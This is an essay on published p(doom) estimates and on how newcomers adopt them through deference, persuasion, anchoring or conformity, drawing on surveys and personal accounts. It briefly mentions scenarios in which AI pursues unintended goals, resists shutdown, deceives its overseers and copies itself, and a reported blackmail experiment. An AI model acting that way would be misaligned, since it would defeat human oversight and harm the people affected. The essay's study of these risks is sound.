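# Borrowed AI doom estimates: how newcomers take their probability of catastrophe from pessimistic figures

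## Doom estimates and where newcomers meet them

A doom estimate, often written p(doom), is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The term began as shorthand among people who work on AI safety. In October 2026, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

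Most people with high estimates have in mind a loss of control, in which companies build a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms people at practically every mental task. The system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and nobody can switch it off. "Doom" also covers harm that people do with AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published in September 2026, uses the word as a catch-all for scenarios ranging from engineered biological weapons to systems that deceive their overseers and copy themselves.

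Much of the debate about these numbers developed in a few overlapping communities, many with ties to the San Francisco Bay Area. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, founded the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a neighbouring movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes, with some disapproval, that movement's growing focus on AI. Student groups at universities run introductory reading courses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants to get elite institutions to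 take the risk seriously, and people who came up through that system now work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

### Numbers that answer different questions

Two people who give doom estimates may have different events, dates and assumptions in mind, so their figures alone don't show whether they disagree, even when both answer "10%" or the figures are far apart.

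Doom estimates don't all refer to the same event. Some speakers mean extinction, others permanent disempowerment (people survive but no longer decide their own future), and others existential catastrophe, a broader term that includes both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this as one reason why published estimates are hard to compare. Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, talks about "AI takeover". In a lecture transcribed in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he describes a world where AI systems with goals of their own are in control, and where anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly after, but this is not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

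The figure of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar problem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his original wording, which refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" and adds the risk from the model itself to the risk from people, organisations and states. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists the same 10–25% in a table of extinction probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a far lower threshold for a "catastrophic" outcome, a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030.

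The period an estimate covers also matters. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts extinction at over 10% within the next decade. Christiano puts takeover at about 10% within the next year, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is roughly 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105). Christiano's yearly risk is therefore about ten times Hubinger's, though his estimate is for takeover rather than extinction.

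Some estimates apply only under certain conditions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a figure that holds only if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. A constant 10% a year would compound to only 27% over three years, so the higher number must reflect that condition, a risk that rises with time, or both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an even more conditional figure from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 75% in a "full-speed takeoff", in which AI development accelerates and nobody slows it down.

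To turn a conditional estimate into an overall one, a listener needs two more numbers:

P(doom) = P(doom | condition) × P(condition) + P(doom | no condition) × P(no condition)

Suppose someone accepts Christiano's 50% risk if the companies fail to act, thinks there is a 60% chance that they fail to act, and puts the risk at 10% if they do act. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34%. Someone who remembers the 50% but forgets the condition ends up more pessimistic than the source.

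### From near zero to near certainty

The table shows recent published figures, with whatever each source supplies about the event and the date.

| Who | Figure | Event and time span | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | below 0.01% | "doom", no date | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10% "not unreasonable" | p(doom), no date | Harford |
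| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | extinction within a decade | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | "doom", no date | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | about 10% | AI takeover within a year | Constantin |
| Paul Christiano | near 50% | takeover within three years, if companies fail to act | EconoTimes |
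| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | extinction, no date | Shendruk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | above 95% | extinction, no date | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | "doom", no date | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Yudkowsky's figure is at least 9,500 times LeCun's. Several of the estimates are also less firm than they look in a table. Hinton is widely quoted as saying 10–20%, but in the recent BBC interview that Harford describes, he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Shendruk's list gives Elon Musk's estimate as 10–30%, while Axios gives it as "up to 20%". *The AI Risk Spectrum*, from August 2025, still lists Christiano at 46%, but that number predates the warnings of November 2026 and should not be used to represent them.

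Surveys give lower estimates, but the data are older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A writer can therefore correctly report either 5% or 16% as what AI researchers think. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes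 as bad as extinction. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method listed those results as still to come, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, are less worried. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI specialists, a gap that Kauk rounds to an order of magnitude. General experts on existential risk had the highest median, 4.75%. Individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, so even these medians leave out a lot of disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a newer figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 gave a 5% chance of extinction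 or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Harford mentions a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Their estimates of the chance that AI kills around a billion people are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One cluster sees AI as a controllable tool, and its members tend to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. The other sees future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety concepts, but the correlation doesn't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or worried people learn more about it. The response rate was about 10%, so the sample is a rough guide at best.

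### How the numbers reach newcomers

Until recently, people had to look for these figures, usually through a blog post, a reading group or a friend. Books and podcasts widened the audience. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, has its estimate in the title. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an event about the book at Harvard, where the organisers asked the audience a version of the 2023 survey question. Before anyone had spoken, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The comparison is loose because the audience had chosen to come and the question included an added phrase about "unimpeded" development. Still, many in the audience had clearly arrived with a high estimate.

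Podcasts give a guest an hour or more to explain a forecast, but more people see the title than hear the explanation. On 16 November 2026, Patel (2026) published the interview *Paul Christiano* under the heading "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that, on the current trajectory, a superintelligence powerful enough to do so would exist within a year. He was not estimating the chance that it would act.

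Lists leave out even more. Wikipedia keeps a table of p(doom) values, and Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is an interactive chart that accompanies a book on the subject. The chart is more careful than most. It groups people by their reasoning about whether control is possible, flags those who build the systems, and includes a caution about direct comparison. A newcomer can also ask a chatbot. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers likely reflect training data, including published expert polls. Someone who asks a chatbot may therefore get other people's estimates, with far less disagreement than those people show.

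Some campaigners now pay to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for content creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Another YouTuber told the fellows that a video on an Anthropic experiment flopped until "murder" replaced "blackmail" in its title, after which it reached 10 million views. Some of this material contains no forecast of doom, and the creators do not always share the campaigners' views. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

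Doom estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, posted a thread accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that it drew more than 170 million views within days. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and added a doom estimate of over 10% within a decade. The next day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explained p(doom) to general readers, and within ten days the story was on a San Diego television station's website.

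The figure changed as it was repeated. In the story on the San Diego site, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reported that industry insiders were warning of extermination "within the decade", but the summary gave no probability. Shendruk, who was writing to debunk the number, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few paragraphs later gave it as the chance of destruction by 2030, although Hubinger's decade runs to 2036.

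Christiano's lectures in Toronto that November, hosted by Hinton, set off another round of press coverage. Gibbs (2026) reported on them for Newsweek in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Wells subtitled the account in *Driverless* "AI will probably kill most of us", whereas Christiano opened the first lecture by speaking of a "high risk" of takeover within three years.

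Some newcomers decide to study the question themselves. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had long worried more about climate change than about AI, though he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed. He recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and decided it was time to think the question through. Others will have less time, or less confidence in their own judgement, and will keep a figure they associate with someone impressive. If they hold it mainly because somebody else does, it is a borrowed estimate, whether it is Yudkowsky's 95% or LeCun's figure of almost zero.

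## Deference, persuasion, anchoring and conformity told apart

Suppose four students hear a well-known AI researcher spend an hour on the arguments and then put p(doom) at 60%. Afterwards all four give 60% as their own estimate. Anna does so because she thinks the researcher knows far more than she does. Ben followed the arguments and thinks they lead to that figure. Carla has no special respect for the researcher, but 60 was already in her head when she tried to think of a number. David says 60% because everyone in his reading group does, and he wants to belong.

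Anna is deferring to the researcher, the arguments persuaded Ben, Carla is anchoring on a number she saw earlier, and David is conforming. Their estimates are identical, but different things should change their minds. If somebody finds a flaw in the arguments, Ben ought to revise his estimate at once, while Anna can reasonably wait to hear what the researcher thinks of it.

### Two kinds of deference

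People defer when they move their view towards another person's because that person holds it, not because of the reasons given. In epistemic deference, they do this because they think the other person is better placed to know, as most patients do with a doctor. People defer to authority because somebody expects it of them, like an employee who carries out a manager's plan while privately preferring another. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, draws a similar distinction and notes that the two often go together. For example, the head of a fire department has the power to give orders because of what they know about fires.

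The overlap makes it easy to slip from one into the other. A new employee at an AI safety organisation may have to plan projects around the director's estimate of 30%. This is harmless as a working assumption, and it lets work start before the director has convinced everyone. But the director probably does know more about AI, so a few months later the employee may believe the 30% without ever having decided to. Status has a similar effect. A student who repeats a famous researcher's number to look well informed can always say they trust the researcher's expertise, and that may be partly true.

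Deference also differs from modesty about one's own judgement. The short personal note *Epistemic deference* points out that a modest person averages the views of the people around them, whereas a deferential person can pick one expert and ignore everyone else. A newcomer who adopts Yudkowsky's 95% defers to him but gives no weight to the many researchers who gave far lower figures in the 2023 survey.

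Deference only works if the newcomer knows what the expert thinks. People who have read one article or watched one clip often have to guess the rest. Someone who takes Christiano's 50% as an unqualified prediction of extinction has deferred to a view he doesn't hold.

### A counterfactual test

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* describes a feature of belief on authority that helps to tell these cases apart. My reason for adopting an authority's belief does not depend on what the belief is, so if the authority had believed something else, I would have had reason to believe that instead.

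This suggests a test, which is to ask whether your own estimate would change if the admired person gave the same arguments but a different number. If the researcher in the example gave the same talk but ended with 6% instead of 60%, Anna's estimate would drop to 6%, while Ben's would stay near 60%, though he should wonder why someone who knows the arguments so well reached such a different answer. Many people would fall somewhere in between. For example, a student who says 50% after hearing 60%, but would have said 23% after hearing 6%, moves 27 points when the researcher's number moves 54, or about half as far.

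The test doesn't separate deference from anchoring or conformity, because Carla's number would probably fall too, and so would David's if his group followed the researcher. Separating them requires further changes to the story.

| Change only this | Anna (deference) | Ben (persuasion) | Carla (anchoring) | David (conformity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher says 6% | falls | stays about the same | falls | falls if the group's number does |
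| A stranger gives the same talk and says 60% | loses her reason for 60% | stays | stays | depends on the group |
| One of the arguments fails | waits for the researcher | changes | stays | waits for the group |
| The answer is anonymous | stays | stays | stays | may change |

The last row matters because people may state an estimate they don't believe. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, a paper on how people's surroundings shape their beliefs, Levy (2025) argues that people often report beliefs they don't hold, to provoke others, to support their political side or for fun. Levy's example is a 2020 poll in which half of Americans said that the QAnon conspiracy theory was true or that they weren't sure. Someone who gives a p(doom) at a party could likewise be showing which side they are on.

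The test has two weaknesses. It relies on people knowing what would change their minds, and they may be wrong about that. Also, arguments about AI rarely lead to one particular number. Ben may have good reasons to think that a superintelligence would resist correction, but he can't work out from them whether the risk is 20% or 60%. If he would have said 25% after hearing the researcher say 6%, the arguments convinced him that the danger is serious, and much of the rest of his estimate came from the researcher.

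### Hard cases

Some people find an argument convincing because of who made it. They pass the test as it stands, since a different number with the same arguments would not change their estimate. But if they had read the same arguments on an unknown blog, they might have looked for flaws and found some. They are deferring to the researcher on how good the arguments are, and their estimate follows from that. This can be sensible, because a respected researcher has probably checked for obvious mistakes. But they risk counting the researcher's reputation twice, once when they judge the arguments and again when they move towards the number.

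*Epistemic deference* quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, without giving a source, as having decided which causes matter most when he "made friends with people whose cause prioritization I trust, and let them convince me". If the quotation is accurate, his friends gave him reasons, possibly good ones. But Shlegeris chose the friends first, and different friends would have made different arguments.

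Other people can't run the test because they have forgotten whose number they took. Their estimate is still borrowed if they would hold a different one today had the source given a different figure. A newcomer who picked up Christiano's old 46% and forgot whose it was has no reason to revise it when Christiano says something new. They may also fail to notice when they have learned enough to judge the question for themselves. One remedy is to keep a separate record of their independent impression, meaning what they would believe on the arguments alone.

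A third group trust an expert to choose the arguments but not the number. They read what the expert recommends and then work out their own estimate, which might change a lot with a different reading list but wouldn't change if the expert's number did. Their estimate isn't borrowed in the sense used here, but it isn't fully independent of the expert either, just as the verdict of a juror who has heard only the prosecution depends on the prosecutor. Taking advice on what to read is still one of the most useful kinds of deference for beginners, since it can draw their attention to considerations they would otherwise have missed.

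### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what newcomers should do with their own reasons once they learn what an expert thinks. On Zagzebski's preemption view, the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim in question. The newcomer still has those reasons but stops using them to settle p. On the total evidence view, the expert's belief is one more piece of evidence, often a very strong one, which the newcomer weighs with the rest.

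The main argument for preemption is about track records. If an expert gets 90% of a series of yes-or-no questions right and a novice gets 70%, with independent mistakes, they will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the expert will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. A novice who always follows the expert gets 90% right, while one who follows their own judgement in a random half of the disagreements gets 80%. Giving weight to one's own opinion therefore seems to lower accuracy unless one can tell when the expert is wrong, and someone who could do that reliably would not need the expert.

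Arnon Keren accepts preemption but objects to this defence of it, because a novice can also suspend judgement and so avoid some errors. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, so the novice still does best by copying the expert, including when the expert says the evidence is inconclusive.

Critics say that preemption throws away good evidence, because a novice sometimes has a relevant fact that the expert has missed. Jäger tells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. The instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't know whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Defenders of preemption answer that experts usually have considered the novice's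 reasons, so a novice who adds them counts the same evidence twice. Jäger isn't convinced, because when you learn that an expert relies on the same reason as you do, you also learn that the reason is probably a good one.

*Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices* (Leonard, 2025) adds a problem for the view that an expert's word replaces all other reasons for a belief. In its example, a physician and a medical intern independently examine the same evidence about a patient's sore foot and reach the same diagnosis. Leonard thinks the patient should be slightly more confident than if only the physician had given an opinion, and slightly less confident if the intern had disagreed. If the physician's word replaces all other reasons, the intern's opinion makes no difference in either case. The example suits the AI debate because a newcomer is likely to hear from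 many graduate students and junior researchers as well as a few famous people.

A model that uses credences, or degrees of belief, was meant to settle the dispute. It takes accuracy as the only goal and makes the newcomer's new estimate a weighted average:

new estimate = w × expert's estimate + (1 − w) × own earlier estimate

Here w is the newcomer's probability that the expert is better placed to answer this question. If the newcomer started at 5%, the expert says 60% and w is 0.7, the new estimate is 43.5%. If w is 0.95, it is about 57%. The newcomer's own reasons drop out, as preemption requires, only when w is exactly 1. Nobody should be completely certain that they have picked the right expert, so the model supports the total evidence view in nearly all cases, although the practical difference is tiny when the expert is trustworthy.

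The counterfactual test measures the same weight, w. The student who moved halfway from an earlier estimate of 40% to the researcher's estimate has a w of 0.5, and would end up at 50% if the researcher said 60% and at 23% if the researcher said 6%.

The formula assumes that the newcomer has no evidence the expert lacks. A newcomer who does have such evidence should ask what the expert would believe after learning it, which is usually hard for a beginner to guess. The formula also assumes that w stays the same whatever the expert says, but w should depend on what the expert says. In a much-discussed example, a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient may have been 99% sure that the doctor knows best, but is even surer that 4,000 pills would be a mistake, and so should stop trusting the doctor on this point.

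Doom estimates can sound outrageous to a newcomer. If that were enough to dismiss an expert, someone who starts out thinking AI doom is a one-in-a-million possibility could dismiss any expert who calls it likely, while someone who starts at 5% could not. Levy warns against relying too much on first impressions, because many true claims sound absurd to people outside the field. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that laypeople should not use their own reasons from within the expert's field to overrule the expert. According to Jäger's summary, however, Grundmann does allow them to check for logical mistakes, conflicts with other disciplines and disagreement among experts. A newcomer who applies the last check to p(doom) will find disagreement immediately, since Yudkowsky and LeCun can't both be right. The track-record argument is also weak here, because no one has a record of forecasting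 human extinction.

*Expertise and Authority* (2019) proposes that experts are authorities to follow in some circumstances and advisors to weigh in others. Grundmann's book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) defends preemption against its ten most common challenges. Zagzebski doubts that percentages capture every kind of trust. She writes of some authorities, "I invest myself in them", with religious communities in mind. Some newcomers may feel similarly about a thinker who changed how they see the future, and they would find it odd to give that person a weight of 0.7.

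### When borrowing is reasonable

Both sides of this dispute agree that an expert's opinion should count for a lot. Zagzebski goes further and argues that anyone who trusts their own mind must also extend some trust to other people's, so the fact that someone believes something is itself a reason to believe it, though often a weak one. Levy treats deference as ordinary reasoning from evidence. Most people can't evaluate vaccine trials themselves, but they can find out what the people who do evaluate them think. A newcomer who can't follow the technical arguments about AI is in much the same position, and would often do worse by inventing a number than by borrowing one.

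Reasonable deference can still lead to false beliefs. Levy notes that for most of history, people who trusted their doctors got bad treatment, but were probably rational to trust them. In Levy's view, people with badly wrong beliefs often reason well from a mistaken idea of who is reliable. Jäger reports a related objection to preemption from Jennifer Lackey, that someone who grows up in a deeply irrational community will choose its leaders as authorities and may sincerely judge that following them is the best way to the truth. One can reply that such leaders aren't real authorities, but Jäger concedes that this doesn't help someone who can't tell the difference.

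Levy's critics Simpson and Handfield describe a doomsday cult whose leader predicts the date of the end of the world and makes up an excuse when nothing happens. They think a follower should notice the excuse and stop believing. Levy agrees that people should be alert to unreliable sources, but rejects any rule of discounting experts whenever they seem to be explaining away a failure. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of doing this, for example over the change from "global warming" to "climate change". Levy advises people to be very slow to conclude that the experts are wrong, and never to do so without help from others who know the field.

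A borrowed estimate is one taken from someone else, and it may be too high, too low or about right. Whether the borrowing was reasonable depends on the choice of source and on whether the borrower understood what the number meant. A person who says "about 20%, because that's Bengio's figure and I can't judge the arguments myself" has borrowed openly, and others can see that Bengio is the only source. The same is true of someone who says "practically zero, because LeCun thinks so".

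## Evidence that people take their estimates from others

Nobody appears to have followed newcomers over time to see where their doom estimates come from. The available evidence is a survey at one public event, an informal poll of Americans, an older survey on a related question, and a few people's accounts of how they formed their views. It suggests that deference is common among people who think about AI risk a lot, but it doesn't show how much of a typical p(doom) is borrowed.

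### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the organisers surveyed the audience before and after. Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and ran the conversation on stage, reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

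Kestin and Soares took their main question, about extinction or disempowerment, from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but added the instruction "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." The answers are therefore estimates conditional on that assumption. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both survey answers for 89 of them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints to call this a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

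| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who had heard little about the subject changed their answers most. Their confidence in those answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The fall among the self-described experts means very little because it comes from two people.

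There was no control group, so some of these people might have changed their answers without hearing the talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. People who left early because the talk didn't impress them would be missing from the results. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing the case for one, although the poll was anonymous. The table is also less reliable because the organisers only asked about earlier familiarity after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide in hindsight that they had known only "a little", which would put the biggest changes in the top row.

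Even if the talk did cause the rise, the survey can't show whether people deferred to Soares or were persuaded by him, because they heard his arguments and his conclusion together. Either explanation would fit the pattern in the table. Newcomers have the most to learn from the arguments and the most reason to think Soares knows better than they do. The experts had probably heard the arguments already and had less reason to defer to him. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. But deference can also make people more confident, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis without necessarily understanding the reasons for it.

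The numbers give a rough upper limit on how much the newcomers deferred during the event. All the groups started from similar estimates, so suppose the newcomers began at 50% and took the book's title to mean about 97%. They moved 12 of the 47 points between those figures, which corresponds to a weight of roughly a quarter on Soares's view if the arguments had no effect, and less if the arguments persuaded them. The estimate is crude because it relies on the midpoints of wide ranges and on a guess about what probability people took the title to mean.

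The survey didn't ask where people's first estimates came from. Those who had heard little about AI risk arrived with estimates about as high as those who had heard a great deal, so the less informed group can't have based theirs on much knowledge of the arguments. They may have picked up a number from the news or a friend, or guessed what the speaker would say. Some may have had no idea and chosen the middle option, which the survey described as "roughly a coin flip". Among the AI experts in Field's survey, by contrast, those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. The difference may reflect who chooses to attend a talk about AI catastrophe.

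### A poll of the American public

An informal 2024 poll by AI Impacts, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, comes closer to testing deference. The group asked roughly 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the probability again. One argument was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

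In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it. The dummy argument did poorly at raising estimates, but two of the real arguments did worse. Respondents rated the dummy the third most compelling of the eleven. Many of the changes were probably noise from people who couldn't remember their earlier answer or had no firm view.

A similar share of the Harvard audience (39%) changed their answers, but nearly five times as many raised their estimates as lowered them. Random changes would rarely be so lopsided, so something about the evening probably did raise people's estimates.

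One of the eleven arguments was that experts put substantial credence, for example 5%, on human extinction. It was the least effective at raising estimates, but this could still be consistent with deference. A reader of the post pointed to the 5%, which was well below respondents' starting estimates (median 11%, average 24%), so most of those who moved towards the experts' figure had to lower their estimates. Giving that figure a weight of only 0.1 would lower the average from 24% to about 22% (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 24 = 22.1).

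If the reader is right, the public did take a number from experts, and it was a low one. But respondents might also have moved towards the 5% just because they saw it, whoever it came from. The poll can't show which explanation is right, and AI Impacts calls it "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking. The results also changed with details that should have made little difference. People gave substantially lower estimates when they clicked on a range than when they typed a number or moved a slider. In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them.

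The public, whose estimates changed so little and so erratically, is unlike the people who join reading groups or move to Berkeley to work on AI safety. Most respondents had no particular reason to care what they answered, and they never met the experts or spoke to anyone who shared the experts' views.

### Whom forum users said they deferred to in 2022

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, conducted in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Respondents named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level. The survey did not ask about doom. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at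 least twice as often as anyone else. The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo (who later co-wrote *AI 2027*), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices changed the order a little but not the overall picture.

The survey is direct evidence that people in these communities knew they were deferring, and that they often deferred to the same few people. It is much weaker evidence of how much they deferred, because someone who put Cotra first might have given her forecast nearly all the weight or only slightly more than their own. Anyone could take part, so the respondents may not be typical even of forum users.

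The number of respondents who named themselves is probably too high. A commenter on the results suspected that people with their own models were more eager to respond, because "it's cool to say you have inside views". Another thought the survey measured whom people claim to defer to, since admitting you have no view of your own is uncomfortable even in an anonymous form. Clarke adds that the line between deferring and having your own view is vague, because nobody has settled how much you must check someone else's view before it counts as yours.

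One of the survey's respondents later commented on LessWrong that they might have claimed an inside view when they really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from "hanging around a group of people". They said Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them more than they thought those forecasts deserved. Part of the estimate was borrowed, because different dates from those two would have changed it, but the survey would have counted it as independent.

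These results are four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey or run a similar one on p(doom). The answers might be quite different for doom, because a person can take a date from Cotra and still make up their own mind about how dangerous the technology will be when it arrives. Yudkowsky, by far the best-known pessimist on the list, was not near the top, so at least on timelines, these users did not simply follow the gloomiest person they admired.

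### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong announcing that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He meant most of it seriously. He wrote that humanity was not going to work out how to make advanced AI safe, or even try very hard, and that people should work to improve its tiny chance of survival because this was a more dignified way to die. The post upset many readers, and one commented that it had brought them to tears.

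Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought that readers of Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity" were reacting to who had written it. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) mainly argued that Yudkowsky's forecasts don't deserve extra weight, but Garfinkel also worried about new members of the community, who may know little about the range of opinion and be especially inclined to defer to famous people. In reflections added after a long discussion, Garfinkel pointed out that "Death with Dignity" had contained few substantial arguments. Garfinkel believed the same post by someone else would have had far less impact. If so, Yudkowsky's beliefs must influence people beyond his reasons for them.

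This is a sensible inference, but the evidence for it is thin. Garfinkel mentions some worrying anecdotes about newcomers without describing them, and nobody recorded readers' estimates before and after the post. People can be very upset by a post without changing their p(doom). For example, the reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed, and objects only to the mindset Yudkowsky proposes, which it calls "demotivating and depressing".

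The timing also suggests that admiration for Yudkowsky isn't the whole explanation. He had said much the same thing in the same terms in a widely read post in November 2021, when he was just as famous. The new element in April was the announcement, which had a memorable title and read like a final verdict.

Readers did learn something from that verdict, because MIRI had worked on the problem for about two decades and its co-founder was telling them that it had failed. Someone who thought Yudkowsky a poor forecaster could still raise their estimate on hearing this. They would be taking his word for what MIRI had achieved, which he was in a good position to know.

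Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him. Yudkowsky has explained his reasoning at great length and has often warned against too much deference. If Garfinkel is right about the reaction, these warnings didn't prevent it.

### People's own accounts

The clearest descriptions of deference come from people who noticed it in themselves. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen used to work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, as a way of making AI safe. When people asked why, he said that a better theory would show what kinds of agents are possible and how to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wishes he had told them in 2016 that it was "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. The technical explanation was also true, and he still considers it useful,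 but it wasn't the main reason.

Benson-Tilsen's account shows why it is hard to detect deference by asking people for their reasons. He could have defended his choice in detail, and an interviewer would have concluded that the arguments had persuaded him. He recognised the deference only later, when he looked back at a group of people who had made similar choices and who, he now thinks, had neglected the work of convincing the public not to build dangerous AI.

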